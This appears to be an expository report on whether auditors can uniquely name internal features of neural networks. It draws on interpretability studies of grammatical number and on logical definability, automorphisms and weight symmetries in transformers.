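# Which internal features of a neural network an outside auditor can identify and name

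## Features, auditors and what it means to single something out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal computations rather than their outputs alone. Researchers look for the parts of a trained network that carry a given piece of information, such as the topic of a text or the grammar of a sentence, and call each part a feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so anyone who wants to know what it learned has to examine the network. In this report, an auditor is someone who did not build the network and must describe its insides in a way that others can check.

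Suppose an auditor reports that a model has a feature for plural nouns. A second auditor has the same model and only that sentence to go on. She wants to find the same feature, test it, and tell her client whether it is still there after the next update. To do that, she needs a description that fits only one component of the network. The first auditor's sentence may well be true and still fit several.

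### A network in numbers

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its input numbers by a fixed number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and usually replaces a negative total with zero, a step known as a ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases. Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and the list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector.

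Here is a network with two neurons that chooses between "is" and "are". Its two inputs are x₁, which is 1 if a word is a noun, and x₂, which is 1 if the word ends in -s.

- Neuron A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- Neuron B = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- Score for "are" over "is" = 2A − 2B

| Word | Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation vector (A, B) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | +2 |
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −2 |
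| runs | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The network gets "mice" wrong, but it will do. Neuron A looks like a feature for plural nouns.

Current language models are transformers, which apply such arithmetic to text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token starts out as a vector called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel shared by all layers. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the vector at a position is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added there. The components that add to the stream are MLP layers, which contain neurons like A and B and work on each position separately, and attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. In "The dogs in the park", the model predicts the verb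 at the last word, and only attention can bring the information that "dogs" is plural to that position. Pythia-70m, a small open model built for research, has six layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide.

### Four things called a feature

"Feature" has no agreed meaning. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) report that other researchers use the word for neurons, directions and dictionary entries. Their own paper uses it for subspaces. Grammatical number is a convenient test case because researchers have looked for it in all four forms.

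The simplest candidate is a single neuron. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, a type of language model older than the transformer, with 1,300 units in its two hidden layers. They switched off one unit at a time and tested the model's subject-verb agreement. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92% to 48%, which is about chance. Unit 988 mattered in the same way for singular subjects. An auditor of that model could write "unit 776" and readers would know which part was meant. But a simple classifier could still tell from the remaining units whether the subject was singular or plural, at least until the next noun arrived.

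Unit 776 is a lucky case. Many neurons respond to several things that have no visible connection, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, but only 5,203 of those explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. Weak explanations from GPT-4 may be part of the reason the number is so low.

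So researchers turned to directions in activation space. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each neuron in a layer. In the network above, the direction (1, −1) computes A − B, which is 1 for "dogs", −1 for "dog" and 0 for "runs". According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions. The weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation vector pushes the output towards that concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions a singular–plural direction in word embeddings as an example, and gives a reason to expect directions, which is that a neuron in the next layer can detect one in a single step. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds for some concepts, with well-documented exceptions.

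Directions also suggest why many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more features if it tolerates some error. This is called superposition. For example, five features can be represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart, like the points of a pentagon. If one feature is active at strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the far two read −0.81. A ReLU with a suitable negative bias removes the false readings and keeps part of the true one. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues saw this when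 they trained small networks on five features. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. With features absent 90% of the time, it arranged all five in a pentagon, so each of its two neurons responded to at least four features. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. As Barez and colleagues stress, it is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

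Several directions taken together span a subspace. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, looked for one in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words and whose vectors have 768 entries. They trained a linear classifier to tell singular subjects from plural ones and took its weights as their first direction, b₁. They then deleted that direction from the data, trained a new classifier, and carried on until they had eight perpendicular directions. With λⱼ for the amount of direction bⱼ in a vector h, they replaced h by

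h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈).

Setting α to 1 deletes the number information; setting it to 2 or more should reverse it. With α = 5, applied at every word position in layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the incorrect one 84.6% of the time. The same operation on words other than nouns and verbs did not hurt BERT's predictions of those words, whereas using a random eight-dimensional subspace made them drastically worse. This is good evidence that the subspace carries number and little else. But the researchers tried no more than eight dimensions, and they focused on eight because it had the largest effect, so the experiment does not show how many dimensions carry number.

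Much current work uses "feature" for an entry in a learned dictionary, also called a latent. The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large set of directions. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and searched them for latents that affect verb number. In the word-embedding dictionary, they found up to eight plural-noun latents, depending on the type of sentence. One activates most strongly on words for people ("women", "farmers", "voters"), another mostly on words for inanimate objects, and a third on words about art, learning and religion.

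It is unclear whether these eight latents are eight features or one. For each latent, Solinsky and Pakhomov took a sentence with a plural subject, set that latent alone to its value in the matching singular sentence, and measured how far the model's verb preference moved towards the singular. On one type of sentence, the eight results range from 20% to 64% and add up to 360%, which could not happen if the latents made separate, additive contributions. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features that should count as one. Dalili (2026) supports this suspicion with a theoretical result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, which shows that a standard SAE, which gives every latent a single direction, can need exponentially many latents to reconstruct a feature as the feature's dimension grows. The eight latents could be fragments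 of one subspace of the kind Hao and Linzen found, or separate things that grammarians group under one word.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and committed to none. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network may have found something people have no word for. Elhage and colleagues wrote with the third in mind, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results for larger models are suggestive by that standard. They found fewer number latents in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, with a single dominant one in each, though these are latents and not neurons.

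### Representing, locating, singling out

The first auditor's sentence could rest on three quite different achievements.

One task is to show that the network represents the plural at all. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) reports that linear classifiers can read number from BERT's vectors for nouns and verbs at every layer, leaving almost no uncertainty about it. This shows that the information is present, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) insist in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that information can be present without any later computation using it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out three conditions for saying that a model represents something: a classifier can predict the property from the activations, weakening that information harms performance, and correcting it where it was wrong improves performance. The third condition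 is needed because a genuine representation can be wrong. All three can hold without anyone knowing which component is responsible, or whether there is only one.

Finding where the information sits is a further step, and the location can change from sentence to sentence. When the subject was the only clue to grammatical number, Hao and Linzen could ruin BERT's verb agreement by altering only the representation at the subject's position, anywhere from the embeddings to layer 6. When another verb also indicated the number, this had no effect because the information had spread to other positions. By layer 12 it had moved to the position of the missing verb. Naming layer 8 narrows an auditor's search a good deal, but that layer still contains a 768-dimensional space at every position.

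To single out a component is to give a description that fits it and nothing else. In the two-neuron network, a direction (a, b) reads a for "dogs", b for "dog" and 0 for "runs". The description "reads higher on plural nouns than on singular ones" is true of neuron A, but it also fits (1, −1) and infinitely many other directions with a greater than b. The description "reads 1 on 'dogs' and 0 on 'dog'" fits only (1, 0), which is neuron A, so it would lead another auditor to that neuron.

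A successful intervention does not close this gap by itself. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a chatbot towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only structure that does so. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, such an experiment supports the claim that intervening on the direction changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set one latent in Pythia-70m, 4:mlp:961, by hand, it strongly and consistently pushed the model towards plural verbs. But when they checked the latent's ordinary values, they found that the model does not use it for the long-distance agreement they were studying.

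### What the second auditor needs

If the first auditor reports "a feature for plural nouns" in Pythia-70m, the second auditor has at least eight latents to choose from, not counting neurons or subspaces. She needs to know which sense of "feature" the report uses, the model version, the layer, the token position, and the test, including its sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran the same search on two sets of sentences. They found three plural latents in the first MLP layer with the first set but only one of those three with the second, although all three worked on both sets. Two auditors who differed only in their choice of sentences could therefore have reported different findings about the same network.

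She could also ask for an address, which names a feature by its position. Solinsky and Pakhomov write 0:mlp:134 for entry 134 in their dictionary for the first MLP layer. This is unambiguous to someone who has their dictionary and the model's weights, but meaningless without the dictionary. Entry 829 in the same dictionary behaves almost identically, so even with the dictionary, an auditor who knows only what the feature does may be unable to tell which of the two her colleague meant.

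If other auditors cannot locate a feature, they cannot repeat or refute a finding about it. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Srinivas argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that different internal structures can produce the same behaviour and lead to different interpretations, so testing a model's behaviour is no substitute for locating the feature. Locating it becomes harder when the developer updates the model. If a regulator has asked for a feature to be monitored, someone must decide which component of the new network, if any, is the same feature. Index numbers don't help because they differ between models. The dominant plural latent is number 533 in Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionary for Gemma and number 440 in the one for Llama. A procedure for finding the feature may transfer better.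 Hao and Linzen repeated their experiment on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points and got similar results. This shows that each version has such a subspace, but not that two auditors examining one version would draw its boundaries in the same place.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence, together with stated assumptions, is compatible with only one value. Often a quantity is identifiable only up to certain specified changes, as when the evidence determines a list of features but leaves their order and scale arbitrary.

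For an auditor, a failure of identifiability may be easy to fix. In the two-neuron network, the weights were already known, and a stricter description was enough to isolate neuron A. The problem would be worse in a network with two parts so alike in their relations to everything else that any description of one, however long, also fits the other. Neither part would then be definable in the logician's sense, and more evidence of the same kind would not help.

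## When a description can pick out exactly one object

Whether a description fits exactly one object depends on what the description may mention. Logicians therefore start by specifying a structure, which is a collection of objects, called its domain, together with certain relations among them. The integers with the relation "less than" form one structure. The integers with both "less than" and addition form another, in which a description can mention addition as well as order.

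The language of a structure has a symbol for each relation, variables (such as x and y) that stand for objects, the equals sign, and the words "not", "and", "or", "if", "every" and "some". A formula is a finite grammatical string of these. In the first-order languages used here, "every" and "some" range only over objects, not sets of objects. A variable is free if no "every" or "some" governs it. A formula with one free variable describes objects, and is true of some and false of others. In the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … under "less than", the formula "there is no y with y < x" is true only of 0.

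An object is definable without parameters if some formula is true of it and of nothing else in the structure. It is definable with parameters if the formula may also refer directly to particular objects, such as p in "x is the next number after p".

Whether a description can pick out exactly one object can depend on which relations it may use. *Pointwise definable models of set theory* (Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz, 2011) uses the real numbers as an example. If a description can use only their order, no real number is definable. If it can also use addition and multiplication, the definable numbers are exactly the algebraic ones, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, so √2 is definable but π is not. Adding the sine function makes π definable as the smallest positive x with sin x = 0.

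### Why a symmetry rules out a definition

An automorphism is a rearrangement of a structure's objects that preserves all its relations. Formally, it is a one-to-one map f from the domain onto itself such that a relation R holds between a and b exactly when R holds between f(a) and f(b), and likewise for relations among any other number of objects. The map that leaves every object in place is always an automorphism, and a structure is rigid if it has no others. An object's orbit is the set of objects that automorphisms map it to.

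Adding the same integer to every integer preserves their order. Such a shift can take any integer to any other, so all the integers form one orbit. The natural numbers under the same order are rigid. An automorphism has to leave 0 in place because 0 is the only number with nothing below it, then 1 because it is the only number with just 0 below it, and so on.

If an object is definable without parameters, every automorphism maps it to itself. The main step in the proof is to show that, for any automorphism f, a formula is true of given objects exactly when it is true of their images under f.

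- For the simplest formulas, such as "x < y", this is the definition of an automorphism. For "x = y" it holds because f is one-to-one.
- The truth of a formula built with "not", "and", "or" or "if" depends only on the truth of its parts. If the claim holds for the parts, it holds for the whole.
- Suppose "there is some y such that ψ(x, y)" is true of a. Then ψ(a, c) is true for some object c. By the claim for ψ, ψ(f(a), f(c)) is also true, so the formula is true of f(a). The converse works in the same way, because f reaches every object, and any witness for f(a) is therefore f(c) for some c.
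- "Every" adds nothing new, since "every y is so" means "there is no y that is not so".

Any formula takes finitely many of these steps to build, so the claim holds for all formulas. Suppose φ is true only of a. Then φ is also true of f(a), so f(a) must be a.

More generally, the proof shows that automorphisms preserve whatever is definable. *Identity and indiscernibility* (Ketland 2011) states this for relations as well as objects. A formula with one free variable is true of every object in an orbit or of none of them. If we consider only the order of the integers, the only definable sets of integers are therefore the empty set and the set of all integers. Distances between integers are still definable, for example by "exactly two integers lie between x and y".

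The complex numbers have the form a + bi, where a and b are real and i² = −1. Conjugation sends a + bi to a − bi, so it exchanges i and −i. It preserves sums. It also preserves products, because (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i and (a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i. Conjugation is therefore an automorphism of the complex numbers with addition and multiplication. Every formula in these operations that is true of i is also true of −i, so the description "the square root of −1" fits both numbers.

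According to the online mathematics reference nLab, the complex numbers also have infinitely many "wild" automorphisms, whose existence depends on Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. Some of these exchange √2 with −√2, so √2 is not definable in the complex numbers either. In the real numbers, √2 is the solution of x² = 2 that is itself a square, but this description fits both solutions in the complex numbers because every complex number is a square.

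### Rigid structures with indescribable objects

Symmetry is not the only obstacle to definition. To see what else can go wrong, it helps to compare rigidity with two stronger properties.

A structure is pointwise definable if every object in it is definable without parameters. It is Leibnizian if, for any two distinct objects, some formula is true of one and false of the other. The name comes from Enayat's *Leibnizian models of set theory* and refers to Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles, which is that no two objects can "differ only numerically" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Identity of Indiscernibles*).

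Jeřábek (2018) states in *Rigid models of Presburger arithmetic* that every pointwise definable structure is Leibnizian and every Leibnizian structure is rigid. The first holds because a formula true only of a distinguishes a from any other object b. The second holds because no automorphism can map a to b if some formula is true of a and false of b, as proved above.

The real numbers with addition and multiplication are Leibnizian but not pointwise definable. Any two real numbers have a fraction between them, and every fraction is definable, so a comparison with that fraction separates them. For example, "x < 22/7" is true of π and false of 3.143. But the formulas of this language are countable, meaning they can all go in a list numbered 1, 2, 3, …, and the real numbers are not. Each formula defines at most one number, so most real numbers have no definition. Some formula excludes any given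 rival to π, but excluding all rivals at once takes an endless series of conditions (between 3.1 and 3.2, between 3.14 and 3.15, and so on). Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, point out that this can happen in any infinite domain, because the conjunction of all the separating formulas may be infinitely long.

A large enough well-order is rigid without being Leibnizian. A well-order is an ordering in which every non-empty set of elements has a least member. Suppose an automorphism f moves some element, and let a be the least element it moves. If f(a) is below a, then f fixes f(a), so f sends both a and f(a) to f(a), which is impossible because f is one-to-one. If f(a) is above a, then f must send some other element b to a. Since f preserves order and f(b) = a is below f(a), b is below a, which is impossible because f fixes everything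 below a. So well-orders of every size are rigid.

In a Leibnizian structure, each object satisfies a different set of formulas. A countable language has only as many sets of formulas as there are real numbers (the continuum), so a Leibnizian structure in that language can have no more objects than that. *Pointwise definable and Leibnizian extensions of models of arithmetic and set theory* (Hamkins 2023) gives this limit and a stricter one for pointwise definable structures, which must be countable. A well-order with more elements than the continuum must therefore contain two elements that satisfy the same formulas, although no automorphism carries one to the other.

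| Structure | Every object definable | Any two objects separable by a formula | Rigid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural numbers under < | yes | yes | yes |
| Real numbers with + and × | no | yes | yes |
| Well-order larger than the continuum | no | no | yes |
| Integers under < | no | no | no |

Smaller structures can also be rigid without being Leibnizian. Jeřábek studied structures that satisfy all the first-order truths about the integers with addition and order, but may contain extra elements larger than every ordinary integer. Suppose one of these elements, a, is divisible by every ordinary positive integer. In this language, a formula with one free variable x can only compare x with ordinary integers and specify its remainders on division by ordinary positive integers. Both a and a + a are larger than every ordinary integer and always leave remainder 0, so they satisfy the same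 formulas. Yet Jeřábek proved that some of these structures are rigid, and that none of the rigid ones is larger than the continuum.

### The math tea argument

The counting step for the real numbers does not show that some real numbers are beyond any definition, though people are tempted to draw that conclusion from it. Hamkins and colleagues call this inference the math tea argument, because one might hear it at a good math tea.

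1. A definition is a finite string of symbols from a countable stock, so there are only countably many definitions.
2. Each definition defines at most one real number.
3. There are uncountably many real numbers.
4. Therefore some real numbers have no definition.

Hamkins and colleagues accept this reasoning for any fixed structure with a countable language. They object when the definitions may draw on the whole universe of sets, as definitions in ordinary mathematics in effect do. To conclude from the first two premises that the definable numbers are countable, we must match each definable number with a formula that defines it. The argument assumes that set theory can express this matching.

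*Every Countable Model of Arithmetic or Set Theory has a Pointwise-Definable End Extension* (Hamkins, 2024) briefly explains why no formula of set theory can express "φ defines x" for every description φ. For any sentence σ of set theory, the description "σ, and x has no members" defines the empty set if σ is true and nothing if σ is false. A formula for "φ defines x" would therefore give a formula for "σ is true", and Tarski proved that no formula of set theory defines truth for set theory.

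The conclusion can be false even when the premises hold. If ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory, is consistent, it has models in which every object is definable, including every real number. To build one, start with a model that has a definable well-ordering of its whole universe, and keep only the definable objects. Whenever a formula about these objects has a witness, the least witness is definable, so it is kept too. Every formula therefore keeps its truth value for the remaining objects, and each definition still picks out the same object. Seen from outside, the new model is countable. But it contains no function that lists all its real numbers, so the theorem that they are uncountable is true in it. Hamkins and colleagues credit the idea to John Myhill, who had already concluded in 1952 that counting names does not prove that there are nameless sets.

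Hamkins proved that every countable model of set theory has a pointwise definable extension in which no original set gains new members. According to Hamkins and colleagues, the argument shows only that if a model has access to a map from definable real numbers to their definitions, then some of its real numbers are not definable.

### Finite structures

A finite structure always has fewer objects than there are formulas, so this counting problem doesn't arise. If the structure also has only finitely many relations, only symmetry can prevent an object from being defined. Caulton and Butterfield show that two objects in a finite domain satisfy the same one-variable formulas exactly when an automorphism carries one to the other.

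To prove it, write the whole structure out as one formula. Let the objects be a₁, …, aₙ, and suppose the aim is to describe a₁. The formula, with x₁ free, is:

There are x₂, …, xₙ such that x₁, …, xₙ are all different, every object is one of them, and *the full record holds*.

The full record has one entry for every relation and every choice of objects. If R holds between a₂ and a₅, the entry is "R(x₂, x₅)"; otherwise it is "not R(x₂, x₅)".

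This formula is true of a₁, since x₂ can be a₂, x₃ can be a₃, and so on. By the earlier proof, it is true of everything in the orbit of a₁. Now suppose it is true of some object b. Then there are objects b₂, …, bₙ that fit the record together with b. The map that sends a₁ to b, a₂ to b₂ and so on is one-to-one and reaches every object, because b, b₂, …, bₙ are all different and there are only n objects. It preserves every relation because the record lists them all. So it is an automorphism, and b is in the orbit of a₁.

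Suppose three dots, A, B and C, are in a row, with a line from A to B and another from B to C. The formula for B amounts to "x is one of exactly three dots, and has lines to the other two, which have no line between them". Only B fits. The formula for A amounts to "x is one of exactly three dots, and has a line to only one of the others, which has a line to the third". C must also fit this formula, because reversing the row is an automorphism that swaps A and C.

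In a rigid finite structure, every orbit contains a single object, and the formula above defines that object. The structure is therefore pointwise definable, and the three properties are equivalent for finite structures, though not for infinite ones.

The formula can be very long. For n objects and a single two-place relation, the record has n² entries. With 1,000 objects, that makes a million entries, plus 499,500 clauses to ensure that the objects are all different. The formula is then a copy of the whole structure with x marked on it, so only someone who already has the whole structure can write it. Some objects have much shorter definitions. In a row of 1,000 objects ordered from left to right, "nothing comes before x" defines the first one. But the theorem guarantees only the long formula, so an object can be definable even if no person could describe it.

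### One definition for many structures

A formula that picks out an object by describing the whole structure is usually useless for another structure, even a similar one. A single formula that works throughout a family of structures would be more useful, but rigidity does not guarantee that one exists. In *On Finite Rigid Structures*, Gurevich and Shelah constructed a family of finite rigid structures in which no single formula defines a linear order on the objects of every member. This holds even in a much stronger logic than the one used here, which allows counting and infinitely long formulas but only finitely many variables in each formula. Each member does have a definable linear order, because every object in it has its own formula.

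Evert Willem Beth's definability theorem, published in 1953, gives a condition under which a symbol P in a first-order theory (a list of axioms) has an explicit definition in terms of the theory's other symbols. The condition is that the axioms leave only one way to interpret P once everything else is fixed, so any two models with the same objects that agree on every other symbol also agree on P. A single formula without P is then provably equivalent to P in the theory.

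If the axioms for numbers with addition, multiplication and an order require every positive number to have a square root, then addition and multiplication leave only one possible order. By Beth's theorem, the order must then have a definition in terms of addition and multiplication, and one such definition is that x ≤ y exactly when y − x is a square. If the axioms instead describe the complex numbers and a constant c, with only the condition that c² = −1, then c could be i or −i, and no formula without c defines it.

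Beth's theorem requires P to have only one possible interpretation in every model, including the infinite ones. For example, P might mark every second object in a finite row, starting with the second. There is only one way to do this in each row, yet no single formula about the order picks out the marked objects in all finite rows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the alternation rule also has infinite models. In some of these, part of the row has no beginning, so the marks there can alternate in two ways.

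### Parameters and constants

When a symmetry blocks a definition, one remedy is to add a constant to the language, which is a symbol that refers to one particular object. This has the same effect as allowing that object as a parameter. Every automorphism of the enlarged structure must then fix that object. Adding a constant for 0 makes the integers under their order rigid, because every nonzero shift moves 0. Every integer is then definable. For example, 7 is the integer above 0 with exactly six integers in between.

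Naming one object may still leave others undefinable. Adding a constant for i rules out conjugation as an automorphism of the complex numbers, but some wild automorphisms swap √2 and −√2 while fixing i, so √2 remains undefinable.

If every object may serve as a parameter, every object p is trivially definable by "x = p". For their question about real numbers, Hamkins and colleagues regard this as a kind of cheating, like defining π as the value of the constant symbol π. They also quote Horatio, the eight-year-old son of one of them, who said, "tell me any number, and I'll tell you a description of it!" His method works only after someone else has singled out the number. An auditor who points at a component of a network likewise supplies the information that singles it out.

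A predicate true of only one object picks out that object, just as a constant does. Caulton and Butterfield consider the difference between the two only notational. Wigglesworth (2018) proposes adding distinguished predicates to the languages of non-rigid structures to defend the view that mathematics is about structures and the places in them.

A parameter can also make its own double definable, even though no formula without parameters separates the two. For example, the formula "x + i = 0" defines −i from i, and the corresponding formula defines i from −i. This cannot happen in models of Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of arithmetic. By Ehrenfeucht's lemma, if b is definable from a different object a in such a model, then some formula without parameters separates them. *Ehrenfeucht's lemma in set theory* (Fuchs, Gitman and Hamkins, 2018) shows that the lemma fails in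 some models of set theory. The counterexample splits a suitable infinite set C of real numbers into two halves, A and B. The pairs (C, A) and (C, B) satisfy exactly the same formulas, but each pair is definable from the other because B is what remains of C after removing A.

### Knowing that there are two

We can prove that −1 has two square roots even without a parameter. The sentence "there are x and y such that x² = −1, y² = −1 and x ≠ y" is true and does not require deciding which root is which.

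Caulton and Butterfield, building on work by W. V. Quine and Simon Saunders, distinguish four ways a formula can tell two objects apart, including these three. Two objects differ intrinsically if a one-variable formula without "every" or "some" is true of only one of them, as "x is spherical" is true of a ball but not a die. They differ externally if the one-variable formula does use "every" or "some", as in "every man admires x", which Caulton and Butterfield take to be true of Cleopatra and false of Caesar. They differ relatively if a two-variable formula is true of them in one order and false in the other. Any two integers differ relatively, because x < y is true in only one order.

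Two objects are weakly discernible if a two-variable formula is true of them in both orders but not of either object paired with itself. The standard example is the philosopher Max Black's universe containing only two identical spheres, a mile apart. Each sphere is a mile from the other but not from itself. The numbers i and −i are also weakly discernible by the formula "x + y = 0", because their sum is 0 but neither gives 0 when added to itself.

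Only an intrinsic or external difference between two objects provides a description that fits one and not the other. Caulton and Butterfield use the word "individual" only for an object that differs in one of these ways from everything else in its structure. In the row of three dots, B is an individual. A and C are distinct objects, but neither is an individual, because any description that fits one also fits the other.

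Some philosophers hope to use weak discernibility to explain what makes two objects distinct. Caulton and Butterfield report the objection that this explanation is circular. The claim that neither sphere is a mile from itself assumes that space is open, since in a closed space a straight mile-long journey could end where it began. But whether space is open seems to depend on which of its points are distinct. The objection is a serious problem for an explanation of distinctness, but it does not affect someone who already knows the relations and only wants to count the objects.

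Weak discernibility can fail too. In a graph of two dots and no lines, the only relation that holds between the dots but not between each dot and itself is being different. In *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology*, Leitgeb and Ladyman (2008) use cases from graph theory to argue that the difference between two places in a structure is part of the structure itself and needs no further explanation, and that mathematicians already treat it that way.

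## Symmetries of neural networks and the argument that they block naming

Two networks with different weights can give the same output on every input. A change of weights that preserves every output is a reparameterisation symmetry. No description can distinguish objects that an automorphism exchanges. If reparameterisations worked the same way, an auditor could name almost nothing in a neural network.

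### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Neuron 1 adds the inputs and neuron 2 subtracts them, so let us call them the sum neuron and the difference neuron.

The order in which we add the two terms doesn't matter, so we can swap the neurons, along with their input and output weights, without changing f. We can reorder the neurons in any layer this way if they all use the same activation function. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, so a layer of ten has 3,628,800.

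We can also rescale a neuron. If a is positive, ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a and its output weights by 1/a leaves f unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this fails for activation functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. But since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its input and output weights without changing f.

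Now swap the two neurons in f and scale the sum neuron by 3. Its input weights become 3 and 3, and its output weight becomes 2/3:

f(x) = −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + (2/3) ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂)

Suppose one auditor has the original network, another has this copy, and the first sends the second a description of the sum neuron.

| Description | Fits in the original | Fits in the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "neuron 1" | sum neuron | difference neuron |
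| "the neuron with input weights (1, 1)" | sum neuron | nothing |
| "the neuron with the largest output weight, ignoring signs" | sum neuron | difference neuron |
| "the neuron with a positive output weight" | sum neuron | sum neuron |
| "the neuron whose first input weight times its output weight is 2" | sum neuron | sum neuron |

The second auditor finds no neuron that matches the description by input weights, so she knows it has failed. "Neuron 1" and "the largest output weight" are worse, because they lead her to the wrong neuron without any warning. The last two descriptions work because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change a sign, and because 3 × 2/3 equals 1 × 2.

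### Rotating the residual stream

A network without activation functions would have far more symmetries. If one layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, we can replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ for any invertible matrix G without changing the output, because W₂G⁻¹GW₁ = W₂W₁. With a ReLU between the layers, most of these replacements would change the output. The exceptions are the matrices G for which applying G before the ReLU is the same as applying some invertible matrix after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls these matrices the intertwiner group. For ReLU, the group contains only combinations of reorderings and positive rescalings of the neurons.

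The residual stream of a transformer has no activation function of its own. Layers write to it by adding vectors and read from it by multiplying with a matrix, so we can rotate the stream if we also adjust every matrix that touches it. Suppose the stream holds (2, 1) and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 3), which gives 2 + 3 = 5. A quarter turn takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and (1, 3) to (−3, 1), and the result is still 3 + 2 = 5. But the first coordinate of the stream has changed from 2 to −1.

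Suppose we multiply everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, by any rotation U, and replace every reading matrix W, including the one that produces the final predictions, with WU⁻¹. The stream then holds Uh instead of h, so each reader computes WU⁻¹Uh = Wh, as before. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) gives these adjustments for the attention matrices.

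They also warn that normalisation and the activation functions in MLP layers give practical transformers less symmetry than this. The activation functions don't prevent this particular change, because they act on the MLP's own neurons after the reading matrix has undone the rotation. Normalisation, which rescales the stream vector before a layer reads it, does matter. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation doesn't change. (It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, but the next matrix can absorb that.) Another method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the choice of axes. According to Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, the rotation symmetry strictly holds only for RMSNorm, and a LayerNorm model has to be rewritten before the symmetry applies.

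### Changes inside an attention head

An attention head computes a query W_Q h and a key W_K h from the stream vector h at each position. How much position i attends to position j depends on the inner product of i's query with j's key:

(W_Q hᵢ)ᵀ(W_K hⱼ) = hᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)hⱼ

For any invertible matrix S, replacing W_Q by SW_Q and W_K by (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves the product in the middle unchanged, because W_QᵀSᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K. The information that the head copies passes through two further matrices, W_V and W_O, and only their product W_O W_V affects the result. We can therefore replace W_V by TW_V and W_O by W_O T⁻¹, for any invertible T, without changing the result.

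So the head's behaviour fixes the two products but not the four matrices. If queries and values have 64 entries, S and T each contain 4,096 numbers that we can choose almost freely. A description of the fifth entry of the query may therefore not hold in an equivalent copy, whereas a description in terms of W_QᵀW_K will.

Tran and colleagues report a theorem that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are all the symmetries of an attention layer. The theorem applies when the four matrices of each head have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. Almost all weights meet these conditions.

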